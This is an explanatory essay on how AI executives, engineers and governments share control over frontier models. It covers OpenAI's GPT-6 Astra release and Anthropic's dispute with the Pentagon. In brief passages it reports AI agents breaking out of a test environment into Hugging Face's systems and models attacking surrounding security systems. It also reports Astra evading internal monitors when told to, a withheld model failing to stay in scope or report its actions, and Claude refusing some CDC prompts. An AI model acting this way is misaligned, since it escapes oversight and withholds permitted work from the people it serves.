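# Who controls advanced AI: company executives, engineers and heads of state

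## What executives, engineers and political leaders each control

A few private companies, most of them American, develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Their chief executives, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, decide what the companies build and when customers may use it. The companies' engineers and researchers run the training, design the tests and know firsthand how the systems work. Political leaders who direct a state's executive power (such as the US president or a prime minister) do not build these systems, but they can use the law, public money and armed force.

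Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the international governance of AI, that states and AI firms hold different kinds of power. States can regulate markets, control strategic supplies and impose costs on firms. Firms decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it.

Governments used to be more closely involved in research. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal writes that public funding drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The kind of model that powers ChatGPT also began in publicly funded universities. But by 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's count, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an earlier essay by Chesterman.

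US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 87 private dollars for each federal one, though the two sums measure different things. Companies spend investors' money on salaries, computers and sales as well as research, and the federal figure leaves out the military. Even if only a tenth of the private money went into research, it would still be more than eight times the federal sum. The gap explains why no government agency trains a rival to the companies' best models, but not who prevails when a government and a company disagree, because most of what a government can do to a company costs the government very little.

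### The control points

A control point is a step in building or using an AI system where someone can allow, change or stop it. The table follows a model through these steps in the United States. For decisions inside a company, it relies on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI measures and what it will do if it finds them. Other developers divide the work somewhat differently.

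| Control point | Who decides | Who can block it | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and chips | Investors and the developer's executives | Investors; for buyers abroad, the US Commerce Department | Withholding money; export controls on advanced chips |
| Training | The chief executive, on the advice of safety staff | The company's board | Reversing the decision; there is no federal licence to withdraw |
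| Testing | The developer, whose engineers choose and run the tests | The developer can keep federal testers out | Declining the federal review, which is voluntary |
| Release | The chief executive or a person he designates | The board; the White House can ask for limits | Reversing the decision; a request |
| Access (who gets which version) | The developer | The Commerce Department, for foreign persons | An export-control directive, which forbids giving them a technology without a licence |
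| Terms of use | The developer drafts them | Large customers, governments above all | Refusing to buy, or insisting on a clause that permits "all lawful purposes" |
| Military use | The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) | The developer | A usage restriction in the contract, which the Pentagon can answer by declaring the supplier a security risk |
| Shutdown | The developer's staff and executives, for models on its own servers | No outsider has a switch; a state must act through the company or its data centres | A court order, or force |

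The US government has the most control over the chips used for AI. According to Segal, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent. US export controls have shown that Washington can keep these chips from others. But how it uses this power depends on who is president. Chesterman notes that in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model). The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on the chips.

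Other government powers depend more on the company's consent. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. According to The Next Web (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers, but participation is voluntary and the order authorises no licensing or preclearance. Later the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners with government approval. That was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on a single unnamed source.

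These differences are called power asymmetries, meaning differences in what two parties can make each other do, or refuse each other, at a given control point. The stronger party changes from one control point to another. The Commerce Department can cut a foreign buyer off from chips, and the buyer has little to threaten in return. At the testing stage, however, the government may have a sophisticated benchmark but still needs the company to hand over the model.

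Engineers appear in the table mostly as advisers and operators. They write the reports that executives use to make decisions, and under OpenAI's framework any employee may raise a concern about a violation or ask for a summary of test results. Some have more direct power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated monitors for internal work with its newest models, which page staff who can stop a workload. But staff can intervene only if they know about a problem. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI did not know until a week later.

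### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how these powers work. Within four weeks, the company delayed the model, rated it more dangerous than any it had made before, and then released it with limits.

A model reaches "Critical", the highest cybersecurity rating in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (security holes unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal from a user. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not written those safeguards at the time, but expected to do so before any model reached that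 level.

After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 6 August it concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, together with a pause on internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

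Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI added that it was rewriting the framework, which it was applying in those same weeks. There is an innocent reason for the rewrite, since much of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. But under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive approves them.

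On 28 August OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. This sequence makes it hard to say whether the company obeyed its own instruction to halt. Some work on the model had continued throughout, under tighter controls, but until 1 September OpenAI had neither confirmed nor ruled out the Critical rating.

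The evidence came mainly from the company's own tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones in V8, a widely used browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

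OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the internal monitors, which alert the staff who can stop a workload.

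OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, were to get access next. OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the first group, Fortune reported.

OpenAI's announcements of these decisions refer to "we" and name no individual. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* quotes two officials who spoke for the company on 1 September: Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, who leads on safety systems. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy and how much remaining risk to accept. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints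 its members and can decide without it. The framework specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster".

The board could have overruled him, since it may reverse a decision where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management, it appointed Zico Kolter, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. It also appointed a retired general, a technology executive and a former corporate lawyer as members. All four are outside the company's management but sit on its board.

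Nobody outside the company had what the literature calls stop authority, meaning recognised authority to stop the launch itself. Federal officials examined Astra before the launch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web judged this less reassuring than it sounds, because the officials could not have required changes. The White House could have asked for limits, as it had in June. The Commerce Department could have tried to keep foreigners from using the model. Congress could have passed a law, though hardly in four weeks. On the eve of the launch, Altman called the federal review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

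OpenAI could have decided either way, though none of this shows that it chose badly. The company gave up several weeks of sales, and later in September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at all. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

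### Accountability and structural power

OpenAI published a good deal about Astra, but publishing alone does not meet the definition of accountability that the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which many writers on public administration now use. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a board. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

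The federal review of Astra falls short of each part of this definition. OpenAI explained itself to the agencies voluntarily. The agencies could ask questions only as long as the company cooperated, and the order set no penalty for an unfavourable judgement. The board comes closer because it can demand reports from the chief executive and reverse his decisions, but the public has no seat on it. The definition also applies to governments. A president who orders a company to limit a model is accountable for that order only if a court or legislature can make him justify it and can undo it.

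A company may also influence a government without lobbying or threatening it, because the government depends on what the company supplies. This influence is called structural power. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described how it works in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Elected governments need jobs and growth, and in a market economy private firms decide whether to invest. Officials therefore anticipate what business needs and avoid policies that might drive investment away. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

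In *States and Markets* (1988), Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the ability to get another party to do what it otherwise would not, from the power to shape the structures within which everyone else has to operate. The four structures she identified were security, production, finance and knowledge. AI companies are strong in production and knowledge, and their investors are strong in finance. States still largely control security, although armed forces increasingly want the companies' models.

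AI policy shows some sign of Lindblom's mechanism. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Chesterman adds that large parts of the economy have come to depend on the companies' success. Structural power is difficult to prove, however, because it leaves no record of meetings or letters. A government that leaves AI companies alone may fear losing investment or may think regulation unwise, and outsiders cannot tell which. The companies also depend on governments, because they need chips, electricity, permits and, in some cases, government contracts.

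The G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in June 2026 showed how heads of government now receive the AI executives they depend on. At a working lunch, President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. President Macron of France, the host, sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* reports that Altman met many of the leaders one-on-one and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies as dependable partners. He, Amodei and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, each posed with Macron in front of the French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister usually sits.

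The executives who joined the leaders for lunch had no vote, and they asked the politicians to take charge. Altman told the leaders behind closed doors, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and Hassabis called for a standards body under US leadership. Axios therefore goes too far in concluding that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". Altman also said that OpenAI was an American company and that US law would govern it, which implied that the other leaders' laws came second. For most of them, depending on the companies also means depending on Washington.

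Axios described the quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration as a small test run for relations of this kind. Segal recounts that Anthropic refused in late 2025 and early 2026 to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even as US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. The designation bars a supplier from some or all federal work. In June 2026, the administration also used an export-control directive to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. Semafor counted this as part of a rapid turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy.

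## The case for giving elected leaders the final say

In that dispute, Pentagon officials argued that voters choose who directs the armed forces, and that a company takes away part of that choice when it forbids a lawful use of its product. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already made this view policy. On 9 January 2026 he instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in late February he told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses.

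When Amodei refused the clause, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces his post in full in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

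Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in February that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. He would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said the department wanted safeguards, provided they suited military work.

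Palmer Luckey made the same case from outside government, though he has a stake in the question as the founder of Anduril, a defence company. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he says that people who want defence companies to go beyond what legislators and elected leaders require are asking for a "corporatocracy". He says the US government decides whom he can sell to, whoever is president. His example of the danger is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, which Google withdrew from in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. Luckey thinks this path leads to Silicon Valley executives having more power over foreign policy than the president.

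In *Anthropic and Alignment*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson asked by what standard anyone should decide which uses to allow, if not by laws that an elected Congress passes. Thompson thought Anthropic's answer was to leave the decision to Amodei, who "is not elected and not accountable to the public".

### From mandate to "all lawful purposes"

Supporters argue that killing in war and spying on citizens are state powers that officials hold on the public's behalf. Voters can remove the leaders who direct those officials, but not a company's chief executive, so a supplier that forbids what the law allows is making public policy without a mandate. On this view, the law should set the limits on military AI, and the contract should let the government do anything within them, as an "all lawful purposes" clause does.

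Anthropic accepts the premise of this argument. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to a particular operation.

The claim about removal is true, but voters' power is indirect. They elected neither Hegseth nor Michael. The president can dismiss both men, and voters can punish the president or his party, but only every few years and with a single vote that also has to cover taxes, prices and everything else. Still, the public has less power over Amodei. Robert Wiblin raises a harder objection in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), where he defends the company's supporters. He argues that people who care about democratic procedure may also consider the outcome it would produce in a given case, and weigh that outcome against their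 commitment to the procedure.

Michael's best evidence that suppliers make policy is the contract he inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he could not do with Claude, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs, which is ordinary work for an army. He then spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while its troops sleep, too many for people to fight off, but an AI system could shoot them down with a laser. Anthropic offered an exception for that and another for hypersonic missiles. Michael concluded that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need or, as he told SecurityWeek, predict what the Pentagon might use AI for over the next 20 years.

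Luckey adds that short, reasonable-sounding restrictions have the same trouble. If a contract allows autonomous weapons for defence only, somebody still has to decide whether "defence" covers a carrier group stationed off the coast of a country that regards its presence as an attack. If the company decides, it is making a military judgement, whatever the parties intended when they signed. This is a good argument against vague terms and against letting a supplier interpret its own terms. It has less force against a narrow restriction that both sides understand, or one that a court interprets. Luckey himself told Axios that somebody could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies" with more tact. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), his concern was that the chain of command, not a company, should be responsible for the use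 of force.

The number of suppliers also affects how far a restriction amounts to public policy. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had been alarmed to find the Pentagon so dependent on one software provider "without another alternative". Until shortly before, Claude had been the only model authorised for classified work, so Anthropic's terms bound everyone who did that work. But at the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and within days OpenAI had agreed to supply its models. When a rival can do the job, a refusal delays the government and may leave it with a somewhat worse model, but it doesn't change the government's policy.

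The argument from mandate therefore justifies the Pentagon in buying AI from another company. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit, wrote in March that the department had the right to choose its AI product and that Anthropic agreed. The argument does not by itself justify forcing a company to sell on the government's terms, or ruining it if it refuses.

Thompson says openly that his argument does not depend on democracy. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it is building a rival to the US military, and no state will tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position or the government will destroy the company or remove its chief executive. Thompson concedes that current models are not nearly so powerful, and he does not want Anthropic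 destroyed. His argument is mainly a prediction about how governments respond to threats. A dictator could make the same argument, so it does not support the claim that voters should decide. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) nevertheless read the column as a case against corporate rule, and noted that the journalist Nilay Patel had called it a case for fascism.

In a simpler defence of the clause, the Pentagon told Semafor that decisions about how to use a model in war belong to the military, as they do with any other technology or weapon it buys. Michael said the country had robust laws on surveillance that had "been run through the democratic process", and that the department had issued rules on autonomous weapons over many years.

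Congress can hold the Pentagon to a statute, but the department writes its own rules on autonomy and can usually rewrite them. An "all lawful purposes" clause therefore lets the Pentagon change part of what it has promised. Common Dreams reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the standard "cold comfort" from a Pentagon leadership that had routinely sidelined career military lawyers.

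Surveillance raises a different problem, because the law may permit too much of it. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Michael replied that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. The companies may be inconsistent, but unlike the government, they cannot arrest people. Thompson took the worry more seriously. He wrote that many supposed safeguards against surveillance had really been limits on how much labour people could put into it, and that AI removes those limits. He proposed new laws and stronger oversight by accountable people, because he thought letting an unelected executive decide would lead to something more despotic.

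Supporters of elected control can also rely on contracts as well as statutes. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) rejects "private sovereignty" over national security and wants governments to make the final decisions on defence. But it recommends that government contracts limit scope, grant audit rights, require incident reporting and include enforceable remedies. A government exercises its authority when it signs such terms, and it can negotiate different ones in the next contract.

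### State ownership and a state-run project

A government that doesn't want to depend on suppliers could own the systems instead. A Fox News opinion piece proposes a limited version of this, in which the state would own its core military algorithms rather than lease them. The proposal is modeled on the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the atomic bomb under central direction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to approach superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, within the decade. He argued that start-ups could neither protect such systems from foreign spies nor be trusted to command them, and he forecast that the US government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government would not have to nationalise the companies,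 which might work for it as contractors, as aircraft makers do for the Pentagon. But a chain of command ending with the president would decide what to train, how to guard it and when to use it, and the chief executives would lose most of the control points. Aschenbrenner preferred this partly because the government already has courts, elections and a tested chain of command, whereas a company has only a board. His dates have not yet passed, and the companies still control training and release.

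Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing the authority among several countries. The United States, its allies and the companies would form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. He starts from the cost of these runs, writing that by 2030 the largest could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, in a data centre that draws five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Only the richest companies and states could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars this would take. Members would join to get access to advanced chips. The partners would begin with a pilot, add money as it succeeded, bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

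Under this plan, an American president would have to share decisions with allied governments rather than hold the sole authority that Hegseth claimed for him. Belfield thinks the partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by technology companies, though whoever captures any single project gains a great deal of power. His plan remains a proposal, and he says such institutions may take years or decades to build. He also expected the cost of training runs to strain private investors, but they have so far kept paying.

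Senator Bernie Sanders would leave the companies in place but change who owns them. In early June 2026 he unveiled plans for an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders argues that because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, humanity should benefit from the wealth.

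Such a fund would be a very large shareholder. It would own half of each company if the companies handed over half of their existing shares, or a third if they issued new shares equal to half of the old ones. But shareholders elect directors and do not approve releases, so the fund could influence them only indirectly, and only if its shares carried votes. Someone would also have to decide who cast those votes. A fund that only collected dividends would make the public richer but leave the chief executives in charge.

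President Trump has considered something similar. On 5 June he told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Buntz, citing press reports, adds that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with the companies about the government buying shares. As of early June, neither Sanders's plan nor the administration's reported talks had given the public a stake.

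Congress could write rules for Sanders's fund into the act that created it. But if the administration negotiated a stake by itself, the president's appointees would presumably manage it, and the officials who reviewed a model before its release would work for a government that profited from selling it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned, just as the United States distrusts the Chinese firm Huawei.

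### Youngstown and the limits of a president's mandate

Most defenders of elected control treat "the government" or "the people" as a single decision-maker. But Michael's account begins with Congress, while Trump, announcing his ban on Anthropic's products, wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. These are different theories of who holds the mandate, and the Supreme Court has had to choose between them before.

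According to Gizmodo, Luckey has cited President Truman's order nationalising the railroads to support the view that a government can make companies comply. Truman is an awkward precedent because he also tried to take over the steel mills and lost. When the steelworkers' union announced a strike in 1952, during the Korean War, Truman feared for the war effort and ordered his commerce secretary to take control of the mills. As Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, he could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to order the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto.

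The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, with Justice Hugo Black writing for the majority, according to Annenberg Classroom. The National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* summarises Black's opinion as holding that the president's authority had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* became the standard way of thinking about such cases. Jackson argued that a president's powers vary with what Congress has done. When a president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his authority is at its maximum, because he has his own powers and all those that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome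 is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. When he defies the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", limited to what the Constitution gives him alone. Jackson put Truman's steel seizure in this last category, because Congress had provided three other ways of dealing with such a crisis and Truman had used none of them.

In AI policy, a president has the strongest legal position when he forbids exports under a law Congress wrote for that purpose and stays within its terms. He would also be in a strong position if he ran a national AI project that Congress had created. Jackson supposed that no one would doubt the power of Congress to "take over war supply as a Government enterprise". A president who seized an AI laboratory because its owners had turned down his contract would be close to Truman's position. Jackson concluded that the executive could not take over a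 facility because of lawful disagreements and run it on the government's terms.

Much of military AI falls in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. For example, Congress has passed no law on whether agencies may use a frontier model to combine purchased records on millions of Americans. Jackson warned that such inertia can, in practice, invite a president to act alone. Gruber complained that Congress was absent from the whole dispute with Anthropic. Only Congress can make the name "Department of War" legal, though both the administration and Anthropic use it. Until Congress legislates, "all lawful purposes" in effect means whatever the president's own lawyers approve.

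The title of commander in chief does not supply the missing authority. Jackson was willing to give a president the widest latitude in commanding forces "against the outside world", but not in using that power in a domestic economic dispute. He wrote that the title did not make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". If one extends this reasoning to the two uses that Anthropic refused, the president's claim is much stronger for autonomous weapons on a foreign battlefield than for mass surveillance of Americans, a distinction Hegseth did not make.

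Youngstown gives companies only limited protection. Anthropic relied on it in 2026, arguing that Trump had no authority to order every federal agency to stop using its products. In August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims but rejected this one, because the company had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. Trump had ordered his own agencies to stop buying a product, rather than taking control of private property as Truman did.

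### Speed and secrecy

Defenders of presidential control reply that security decisions cannot wait for Congress, let alone for a company. Michael's favourite example is a barrage of hypersonic missiles that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for people to choose targets. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team had suggested he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called this "patently false", and Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

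If Michael's account of the conversation is right, the arrangement was absurd, as he says. But 90 seconds is too short for the president as well. A system that fires by itself follows rules that people wrote months or years earlier, and Congress has time to help write them. A fixed contract term also takes no time to apply. There is no time to ask permission in the middle of an attack, but that doesn't settle who should set the rules beforehand.

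A related fear is that a model might refuse an order during an operation. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the department used Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Yet a model can decline a request even if no one at the company decided it should. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The military has good reason to insist on testing for such refusals before it relies on a model, and it could do so under almost any contract.

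The justices in Youngstown also disagreed about emergencies. Tom Clark voted against Truman but thought the Constitution gave presidents extensive authority in a grave national emergency, as vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* records. Jackson suspected that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany's Weimar Republic, whose governments invoked the power to suspend individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had them suspended for good. Britain also fought two world wars under emergency powers, but Parliament granted them, and it supervised and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Congress could follow that model by giving a president wide discretion over military AI in advance while keeping the power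 to withdraw it.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the argument that elected leaders have a mandate. Michael said the talks with Anthropic soured after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor that gave the military access to Claude, how the model had been used in the raid. Michael regarded this as an attempt to get classified information. Anthropic denies his account and says it discussed only routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, a government has obvious grounds for keeping the details of a raid from a supplier, but weaker grounds for keeping them from the congressional intelligence committees, whose role is to receive such information.

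Voters are in a worse position than either, because they cannot remove a leader over a programme they have never heard of. Thompson acknowledged this difficulty. He recalled that Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had shown that the National Security Agency could be "aggressive and creative" in interpreting what the law allowed. He added that one might have hoped the telephone companies of the time would take a stand as Anthropic did.

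## The case for letting companies refuse

Anthropic does not claim a say in military operations. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended only two usage restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He said these concerned "high-level usage areas". They are the company's red lines, which it would not drop.

There are four arguments for letting a company hold such lines: a seller may choose its customers and terms, a developer knows better than a buyer where its model is unreliable, the law does not yet account for what AI makes possible, and a country is safer when more than one party can refuse. Some of these arguments support only one of the red lines, and some would also justify refusals that Anthropic's admirers would dislike.

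### What the red lines exclude

Amodei set out both restrictions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The surveillance restriction protects people in the United States. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so an agency could still use Claude to sift messages it had intercepted abroad. The word "mass" also seems to leave room for investigating a particular suspect. Amodei wanted to rule out automatically assembling purchased records into profiles of Americans in general.

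The talks broke down over this use. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who spoke to people on both sides, reports in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) that Michael offered to sign if Anthropic deleted one clause barring the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. Klein's guest was Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who later became one of Anthropic's independent defenders. Ball explained that in national-security law "surveillance" means acquiring private information, and that information anyone can buy does not necessarily count. A contract could therefore forbid surveillance and still let an agency buy the location records of millions of phones and analyse them with a model.

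The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune pointed out that the dispute might depend on how each side defined those terms. Anthropic told the magazine that the Pentagon's latest wording came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The restriction would still let Claude analyse intelligence, help plan an operation or recommend a target, provided a person decided whether to fire. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. The restriction is also provisional, because Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical but objects to building them on today's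 models.

Michael describes the company's terms as much wider. In November he told CNBC that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the contract he inherited or the company's standard terms. Ball says Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop many restrictions and kept only two, and the emails a court released in the summer support his account. Constantin found in *Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout his correspondence with Michael.

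### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of an AI platform that runs Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He added that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

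His answer follows from the definition and shows how little the red line requires. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But the published definition sets no minimum review time, so an officer who approves a target in ten seconds is as much "in the loop" as one who studies it for an hour. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that the important question has always been the use of AI in the paperwork of war, including targeting, rather than robot armies. On that view, Anthropic drew its red line in the wrong place.

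Amodei replied that terrible mistakes will happen in war but that "a human makes the final call", according to a Bloomberg summary reprinted in Modern Ghana's *Dario Amodei Addresses Reports of Claude’s Role in US Military Strikes* (2026). His reply is at least consistent with what he told the Pentagon. Critics cannot fairly accuse Anthropic both of seeking a veto over operations and of failing to supervise them. But Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it might never learn of a breach of its red lines.

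### Choosing customers and terms

A seller can usually decline a sale, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei did not dispute the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and he offered to help it do so.

Ball thinks Anthropic's terms were less strange than the Pentagon claimed. In an interview with the economist Russ Roberts, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he said the government constantly buys software on commercial terms that restrict its use. He thinks the odd clause is "all lawful use", which a contract for a missile does not contain. The Trump administration had also accepted both red lines in the summer of 2025, when it expanded Anthropic's contract to as much as $200 million.

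Roberts argued the opposing case with a deliberately absurd example, in which a company builds a better nuclear warhead, sells it to the government and then withholds it because it dislikes the reason for a war. Ball thought nuclear weapons were a poor analogy for AI but accepted the point about contracts, and offered a more realistic example in which a company insists that the military use its models only in wars that Congress has declared. The United States often fights without a declaration, so this term would take a side in an old constitutional argument. Freedom of contract protects that term as much as it protects Anthropic's, and it would also protect an executive who refused to let the army use his model to defend an ally he disliked. So the argument gives companies a right to refuse, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to welcome the refusal.

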